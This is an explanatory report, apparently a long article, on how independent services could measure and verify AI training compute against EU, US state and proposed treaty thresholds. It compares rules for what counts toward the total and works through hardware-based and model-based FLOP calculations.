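# Services that verify AI training compute and stop training runs at a legal threshold

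## The legal thresholds and the work a measuring service would do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used this number to decide which models to regulate most closely. Each law sets a compute threshold, above which the developer (the organisation that trains the model) takes on extra duties. Several groups have also proposed international agreements that would forbid training above a limit. All of these rules depend on knowing the total, which at present only the developer calculates. An independent verifier, which could be a firm, a non-profit or a public body, would measure the total, compare it with the developer's figure and, where a law set a hard limit, help to stop the run.

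### What a training run is

A large language model turns inputs into outputs using billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more specific datasets. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, says the later stages use far less compute than pre-training. That was true of models at the time but may not be true of later ones. The American state laws described below count the compute used in all these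 stages.

Each adjustment of the weights takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such operation, on numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count measures the total work done, which the same article compares to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips performs in one second. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, and a cluster half as fast takes twice as long. To tell whether a run has passed a threshold, an inspector therefore needs to know how long the cluster ran and how much of its capacity it used, as well as how big it is.

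### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator trying to identify the most capable models can use compute estimates before training starts, while capability tests require a finished model. A large run takes months of planning and a reserved block of machines, so the developer can estimate its total compute in advance. The law-journal article lists this among the reasons for using compute, along with the fact that nobody can train a model without it and that it is a single number. Another reason is that runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

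The article also lists compute as verifiable after training, and the physical basis for that claim is sound enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls compute detectable, because training needs buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power, and excludable, because governments can restrict who buys the chips. These properties suggest that an outsider could check a compute figure, but Ansari surveys the methods for doing so and finds many of them immature. People also dispute whether compute tracks what a model can do, and even the article's case for thresholds treats them as a filter that triggers a closer look.

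### The European threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) falls into the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, though some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose and some that don't meet them are.

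*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out the procedure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show this. The developer may argue at the same time that the model presents no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission learns of a model that should have been on its list but was not, it can designate the model itself.

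Only developers above 10^25 FLOP send evidence of their training compute. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 sends nothing, although a regulator would most want to check that figure.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and misuse. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office can also demand technical documentation and corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

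The 10^25 FLOP threshold has become dated as training compute has grown. The law-journal article cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, a rate at which it rises tenfold in about a year and a half. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission has the power to amend the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to raising it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A low threshold gives a verifier more models to check, many of them from developers with less experience of regulators.

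### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in the world to take effect. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the 10^26 threshold as revoked. In the hardware paper, Ansari fairly concludes that this kind of reporting is administratively workable, but that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a developer had a reason to mislead.

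Three states still use the figure of 10^26. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats that definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) on the New York State Senate's site. Illinois uses the same threshold in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

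All three states use both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a company. A company that passes 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A frontier developer is "large" if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments. New York at first defined large developers by compute as well, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue. Revenue is easier to check because accountants have long audited it. The compute test still applies, so a rich company with no model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer.

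Illinois goes further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The definition of a frontier model is in a different section, and the audit clause does not require the auditor to recount the training operations.

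### Limits that would forbid a run

A developer may legally cross any of the thresholds above, but doing so triggers additional duties. Some proposals for international agreements instead set compute limits above which the training itself would be illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI development and finds that four give figures for such a limit: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

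| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above | Clusters forbidden above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100 chips | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

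(The H100 is a chip that Nvidia builds for AI work. Post-training means the stages after pre-training.)

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs at a tenth of the size at which the EU asks developers only to notify it. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would allow licensed runs up to ten times the American state threshold.

The limits on speed affect what a verifier has to check. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, over three years, to reach their limit of 10^27 FLOP. Under that plan, a verifier would mostly need to confirm that no cluster was too fast and that no developer was joining several together. At Aguirre's maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, a run would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than four months, so someone would also have to keep count of the total compute used.

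A prohibition also leaves much less room for error. A developer that finds after training that it has passed 10^25 FLOP can send the Commission a late notice and begin its risk assessment, but one that finds it has passed a prohibited limit has already created the forbidden model. A strict limit therefore requires a running count during training and a margin below the limit to allow for errors in the count.

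### Where today's figures come from

In April 2026, Ansari's hardware paper reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that they all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate, that the developer had disclosed every relevant run, or that nobody had evaded a threshold by, for example, spreading training across reporting boundaries.

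The EU comes closest to having something to check, because developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and the AI Office can ask for it. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests on safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and another on copyright and summaries of training data. Neither set covered compute totals. A developer that answers such a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, but the fine is a deterrent only if the Commission can detect this, and the developer writes the documentation.

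The American states do not collect a figure for training compute. California's transparency report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar items, and Illinois requires the same list. New York's separate disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. An outsider can infer from a filing only that the developer puts its model above 10^26 operations, and a developer that puts its model below that threshold does not have to file.

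California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This requirement covers only how the definitions are drafted and doesn't assign anyone to do the verifying. New York's new AI office could go further, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

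### The verifier's tasks

A service that measured training compute for a regulator would have six tasks, roughly in this order. An ambiguity in the first affects all the others.

1. Fix the counting rule. Somebody has to decide which operations belong in the total, for instance whether to include the computing that produced synthetic training data. The Commission has done this for the EU in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. The states have one sentence each, and the law-journal article found no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

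2. Calculate the total under that rule, either from the chips and the time they ran or from the size of the model and its data. Developers do this for their own models, since they cannot otherwise know whether the law applies to them.

3. Take readings that the developer does not control. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips themselves still need research and development. No regulator in Ansari's review had set up a system for checking developers' totals against such readings.

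4. Check the declaration, meaning test whether the run that the developer describes could have produced the model with the stated number of operations. One proposed method is re-running, in which the verifier repeats part of the job and compares results. Nobody does this for any legal threshold.

5. Look for undeclared runs. A perfect count of one run reveals nothing about another that the developer kept quiet. The nearest public work comes from the research group Epoch AI, which, by Koopmanschap and Barten's account, has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That finds buildings and leaves open what the chips inside are doing. Intelligence agencies may know more.

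6. Report the result, or stop the run. Developers make the reports that exist, about themselves. None of the four laws sets a compute limit at which training must stop, and the Commission's power to restrict market access bears on the sale of a model, which may come long after the training has finished.

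## What must be counted in a training run

A FLOP total has no definite meaning until a rule fixes what goes into it. Take an invented developer that has just finished a model and has logged every operation its chips performed along the way:

| Work | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 |
| Activation recomputation | 2.4 × 10^24 |
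| Discarded branches | 2 × 10^24 |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for use in training. In activation recomputation, the training software repeats some calculations to save memory. Discarded branches are versions of the model that the developer trained for a while and then dropped.

The raw total is 1.64 × 10^25. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leaves out the last two rows, which gives 1.2 × 10^25. A rule that also left out the synthetic data would give 0.9 × 10^25. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so whether the developer has to notify anyone depends on the rule. The largest total is 1.8 times the smallest, a wider gap than the 30% error the Commission allows in an estimate.

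### Four sets of rules

Four documents are detailed enough to compare. The only official one is the Commission's annex, which interprets the AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for its rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The annex builds on recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of the total. The Commission generalizes from this list that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the annex uses a narrower count that covers only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights, so a developer may need to calculate two totals for one model.

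*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting any computation that directly updated the final model's weights or created inputs that depend on the state of the model at that moment. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published the external study.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published the short brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The remaining rules come from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which is mainly concerned with developers gaming the count. Under three of its seven principles, developers count everything they spend in developing the finished system, except the compute behind free open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four are to make reasonable estimates, itemise reports, set separate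 thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | No, if other models could reuse it | No rule | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if other models could reuse it | No rule | No, unless the developer itself released it recently |
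| Training a teacher model | No | No, unless teacher and student learn from each other | No rule | Yes, unless the teacher is an open model |
| Discarded branches | No, if they only taught people something | No | No | Yes |
| Merged models | Yes, all of them | Yes, with any shared base counted once | Yes, if the developer then trains them together | Yes, under the general principle |
| Inactive parts of a mixture-of-experts model | No special rule | No | No special rule | No special rule |
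| Activation recomputation | No | No explicit rule | No | Yes |
| Safety work | Training yes, testing no | Training yes, testing no | No rule | No, if it adds no capability |
| Low-precision operations | Yes, same as any other | Yes, same as any other | Yes, same as any other | No rule |

For the hypothetical developer, Casper and colleagues' principles give a total of 1.64 × 10^25, assuming that none of the work was purely for safety. Erben and colleagues' test gives 0.9 × 10^25 if recomputation is excluded. They don't explicitly say whether to exclude it, but they build on the Forum's brief, which does. The Forum has no rule for synthetic data, so its total could be 0.9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^25, depending on whether synthetic data is counted.

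### Synthetic data

The Commission counts the operations a model performs to generate private training data, including any data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their main reason is that such data can train any model, much like a collection of human writing, so the compute does not belong to one model in particular. They add that an auditor cannot easily tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model. Rejected samples also make the compute hard to estimate, since one finished sample may have taken ten attempts or a hundred. These are fair practical objections to the Commission's rule. But recital 111 names synthetic data generation,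 as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, and excluding it would let a developer reduce the counted compute by using less for training and more for generating data.

The Commission's rule exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public text. The invented developer could therefore publish its dataset and lower its total from 1.2 to 0.9 × 10^25 without changing the model. Casper and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggest that regulators still count open resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the model's development began. A developer could wait six months, but it would then be training on older data.

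The Commission's wording covers private synthetic data regardless of who generated it, but a developer that buys such data from an outside supplier may not know how much compute the supplier used. Casper and colleagues would let the buyer estimate it from what is known about the supplier and the market price of compute. They also want a separate threshold for money spent, because a developer close to the compute limit could pay people to write data, which is expensive but uses no compute.

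Reinforcement learning blurs the line between generating data and training on it, because the model learns from its own answers. Erben and colleagues' second question works well here. They apply it to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. The search counts because the positions it produced depended on how well the system played at that stage and would have been much less useful for training a different one. A rule limited to weight updates would have covered about 0.2% of the compute.

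### Teacher models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train a teacher model toward its student's total. The final version lets developers leave it out, without explanation. A likely reason is that one teacher can train dozens of students. If the teacher's full total counted toward each of them, a small model meant for phones could fall into the same legal class as the largest models in the world.

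Casper and colleagues call this exclusion the "distillation loophole" and consider it the most important one to close. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that was one of its teachers. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, 10^24 to have it write private training data, and 5 × 10^24 to train the student. Under the final guidelines, the student's total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, because only the writing of the data and the student's own training count. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, the teacher's training also counts, which brings the total to 5.6 × 10^25.

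The teacher would still be above the threshold in its own right if the developer put it on the EU market. A developer that kept its teacher in-house could argue that the model was not on the market. However, the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether training a student model qualifies.

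Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to train a teacher model whose weights stay fixed, but count the operations the teacher performs during the student's training if its outputs are tailored to the student. If the teacher instead generates ordinary text in advance, they treat the text as reusable synthetic data and leave out the compute used to generate it. A developer could therefore lower its total by having the teacher generate all its outputs as text before the student's training begins.

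### Discarded branches

Developers try out many versions of a model and drop most of them. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the dropped versions from the compute count because the final model does not explicitly contain anything from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the dropped versions to earlier research that benefits the whole field. Casper and colleagues object that a developer could then keep a large share of its development work away from oversight. They concede that research is a grey area, since a company may use the same finding in several models.

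The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. This works for the ordinary case of a team that tests two training methods and adopts the better one, but less well for a developer that trains ten full candidates and releases the best. The nine rejected models are much like the 90 rejected samples, which the Commission counts because the selection depended on them. The wording also leaves unclear whether the exclusion applies when an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself.

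Developers could also avoid counting some compute here by mislabelling it. A developer that generated ten batches of synthetic data and kept one could describe the other nine as failed experiments, which do not count, instead of rejected samples, which do. A verifier would need records made when the data was generated to tell the difference.

### Activation recomputation

As a model processes a batch of data, it produces many intermediate results, called activations. The training software needs them again when it works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later.

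The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both exclude calculations that are repeated to save memory. The Forum's reason is that the repeats do not make the model more capable. Two developers could train identical models, one on chips with plenty of memory and one on chips without, and it would be odd if only the second crossed a threshold because it had to repeat calculations. Casper and colleagues would count the repeats because the chips perform them and because, in their view, every exclusion of this kind gives developers a chance to hide work.

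The Forum and the Commission have the better argument on this item because the abuse has a natural limit. The backward stage takes about twice as many operations as the forward stage, so repeating the whole forward stage once adds about a third to the operations used in training. The invented developer's figure of 2.4 × 10^24 is 27% of its pre-training and reinforcement learning combined, which is plausible. If it had claimed 6 × 10^24, a verifier would have good reason to ask what else the figure included.

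### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Developers can combine the weights of several trained models into one, for example by averaging them. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights. It also counts the compute behind existing weights when a developer starts training from them. Erben and colleagues sensibly suggest that when merged models share a base model, its compute should be counted once and added to the compute spent separately on each. They also warn that merging usually adds less capability than the summed compute would suggest, so counting it in full may discourage a useful technique.

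The Frontier Model Forum counts combined models as one if the developer trained them together at least in part. It treats a chat model and a separate safety filter as two models, even when customers see them as one product. Erben and colleagues likewise do not add up the compute of models that work side by side, reasoning that a group of models rarely has abilities that no single member has. A company could exploit this by selling a service that passes each request to one of several models, all just below the threshold.

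A mixture-of-experts model has many internal sections, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given piece of text. Erben and colleagues count only the weights that are active at each step. The chips do not carry out the other calculations, so leaving them out is hardly an exemption. For a model with many weights set to zero, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on the other weights, while Casper and colleagues would also count multiplications by zero whenever the hardware performs them.

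When a developer builds a mixture of experts from models it has already trained, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute of the largest model instead of the sum. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP before any joint training, compared with 9 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule. They admit that developers could hide compute this way, but they see no sign of it yet and prefer the simpler measure. This is still a weakness in their scheme, and it fits poorly with their own advice to add up the parts when a developer fuses a text model with an image model.

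### Safety work

If safety training counts towards a threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, removing images of child abuse from the data, or testing for threats to national security. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

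Erben and colleagues advise against exempting any training technique because of its purpose, since the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful, as reinforcement learning from human ratings does. With such an exemption, a developer could label most of its fine-tuning as safety work, and the auditor would have to judge the developer's intent. The Commission's rule is easier to check. It counts anything that changes the weights and excludes evaluations and adversarial tests, because they do not improve the model. Counting safety training penalizes it slightly, but this would matter only to a developer already very close to the threshold.

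### Number precision

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits make it less precise. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations per second. The three rule sets that address this count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of operations.

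The rule is harder to apply in extreme cases such as BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on single-bit values. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the count for a large model by a factor of about 38. But they derive that factor from the energy the operations use, not the number of operations, so it is inconsistent with counting all operations equally. A verifier should not accept a lower count on this basis.

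The AI Act, unlike the American state laws, mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained largely with whole-number arithmetic could try to argue that the EU's threshold did not apply to it.

### Small items and itemised accounts

Some of these disputes involve tiny amounts of compute. Using methods published by AllenAI, the developer of Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues calculated that one late stage of the model's training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. They propose that developers need not track techniques in detail if those techniques together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

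Allowing 20% of compute to go untracked is generous to developers near a threshold. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could report 9.9 × 10^24 and leave 2.4 × 10^24 untracked, which is just under 20% of the true total of 1.23 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues reply that compute estimates are no more precise than this and that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable if crossing the threshold only triggers a closer look, but not if the law forbids any run above it.

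Casper and colleagues propose that developers instead file an itemised report that describes each activity and its purpose, gives the calculation and the resulting figure, and justifies any estimate or exemption. The Commission asks only for a total to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. The itemised report is much more useful to a verifier, because nobody could tell from "1.2 × 10^25" alone what the developer had left out. With the five rows at the start of this section, anyone could work out the total under any of the four rule sets, and could adjust it if the rules changed without starting again.

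### What counts as one model and one run

All these rules count the compute used to make "the model", which assumes that people agree on where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission starts the count at the large pre-training run and ignores any smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the developer later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same model, even after release.

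In the draft, a developer's own modifications could create a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts. The final text changed this, so a developer cannot restart the compute count by giving an updated model a new name.

The total therefore keeps growing for as long as the developer keeps training. A model released with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and updated with another 3 × 10^23 every month would pass the 10^25 threshold at the fourth update, when its total reached 1.02 × 10^25. This is why the guidelines tell developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. A developer might argue that training after release doesn't count, because recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

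Parallel versions are harder to count. Suppose a developer makes ten specialised variants of that same model, each with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning. Each variant has 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, but the developer has used 1.4 × 10^25 in all. Erben and colleagues would assess each variant by its own weights and find it below the threshold. The Commission's text, read literally, treats all later work on the base as part of one model, which would put the family above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum addresses a related problem, in which several variants each exceed a threshold, by asking developers to report only the best one every six months, with "best" defined by the developer. Casper and colleagues leave the question open but mention that lawmakers could regulate developers or whole families of models instead.

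Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training is making it unclear what counts as a separate run. A developer that never stops training, and releases a copy of the current weights every few weeks, has no final day on which to total the operations. One workable solution is to keep a running total for each saved copy of the weights. A new copy starts with the total of the copy it came from and adds the operations performed since then. When the developer merges two copies, the operations in their shared history count only once. Every copy then has a definite total on any date, even if it is unclear which run the copy belongs to.

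Whether compute is counted per run or includes inherited totals would matter most under a treaty that banned training above a limit. If the treaty counted each run separately, a developer facing a limit of 10^25 could do three runs of 6 × 10^24, each starting from the weights of the one before, and end up with a model that had taken 1.8 × 10^25. Counting inherited compute would prevent this, but any model that its developer kept updating would eventually reach the limit. The developer would then have to stop improving it or replace it with one trained from scratch.

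The Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough guide, such a company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the cutoff relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it expects few companies to reach the cutoff for now.

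A model can therefore cross the threshold without anyone having to report it. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer stayed below 10^25, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the guideline neither would normally have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indication, but it would first have to find out about the model.

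## Calculating the total from the chips or from the model

Once a rule defines which work counts toward the total, the developer can calculate it from the chips or from the model. The European Commission's guidelines describe both methods and let developers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

### From the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

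C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, as listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported using 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. This gives N × L = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50%, so with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

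If a cluster grows during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period in which the number of chips was constant and adds up the results. For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is accurate only if all the types ran for the same time at the same utilisation. Calculating each type separately and adding up the results avoids this problem and is no harder.

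### From the model

The second method needs only the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, which here means the weights, and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform with each weight for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes a prediction. The chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, the software calculates how the prediction error would change if the weight changed, and uses the result to adjust the weight. It also calculates how the error would change if the incoming number changed, and uses that result to adjust the weights in the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the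 backward pass takes four operations and the full cycle takes six.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it, including repeats. The Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset for D instead would give a total 164 times too small.

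Generating text, as developers do for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, takes two operations per weight per token because there is no backward pass. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training data, and the developer then trains the same model on the best tenth. The generation takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 2.4 × 10^23. The Commission counts the rejected samples too, so a developer that recorded only the tokens it trained on would miss more than three quarters of this compute.

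### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It is an old model by now, but it makes a good example because Meta published unusually full data about it. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues give the same figure and compare it with 4.06 × 10^25, the result of a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. The simple formula is about 6% too low.

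For the hardware method, Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, so the whole cluster had a peak of 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Suppose the chips averaged 40% of that. They would then have needed 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to reach the same total:

16,384 × (5.9 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Sixty-eight days is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say large runs usually last two to four months, but this is a weak check because a different assumption about utilisation would have given a different length. The table shows how much the total for a 68-day run on this cluster depends on the assumed utilisation and number format.

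| Utilisation | Total with 16-bit numbers | Total with 8-bit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

Every figure in the table is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a verifier who knew only the number of chips and the dates could say that the developer had to notify the Commission. The American threshold of 10^26 is harder to check. If the verifier knows that the run used 16-bit numbers, the total stays below the threshold even at full utilisation, which is impossible in practice. If the chips might have used 8-bit numbers, the verifier also needs to know the utilisation.

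### Utilisation

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues say language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed, a share known as utilisation. If someone assumes 40%, the true total could be 50% lower or higher than their estimate, which makes utilisation the largest source of error in the hardware method.

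Knowing the type of chip does not narrow the range of possible utilisation much. In an engineering post, NVIDIA reported that customers' clusters often train 8% to 12% more slowly than its own reference cluster with identical hardware and the same workload. In one case, the causes were a power setting on the ordinary processors that feed work to the AI chips and background programs competing for those processors. Another cluster had a 31% gap caused by a network setting. Its individual machines looked healthy, and the problem appeared only when 512 chips were training together, so a short test on a few machines would have given a verifier the wrong utilisation.

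The developer has to measure utilisation over the whole run, as the share of peak speed that its chips deliver. Common monitoring tools use "utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip is doing anything. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still deliver 40% of its peak speed. The Commission's phrase, "average percentage of GPU utilisation", could mean either measure, and a developer that entered 95% in the formula instead of 40% would more than double its total.

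### Number format and peak speed

Operations count equally at any precision, but an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer using the hardware method therefore has to look up the peak for the precision used in training.

Most runs mix number formats. Erben and colleagues recommend considering only the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up nearly all of the work, and ignoring the small remainder that the chips do at higher precision. If a developer trained for 50 days in 16-bit and then 18 days in 8-bit, it should apply the formula to each period separately, using that period's peak speed and utilisation. If it used the 16-bit peak throughout, with an 8-bit utilisation figure for the last 18 days, it would count only half of the work done in those 18 days.

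Some chips also have a mode for models in which half of the weights are zero, in a fixed pattern. The chip skips the zeros, so the datasheet lists a separate, higher peak for this mode. Using that peak for an ordinary run would inflate the total.

### Long texts

The formula 6 · P · D leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, because there are more earlier tokens to process.

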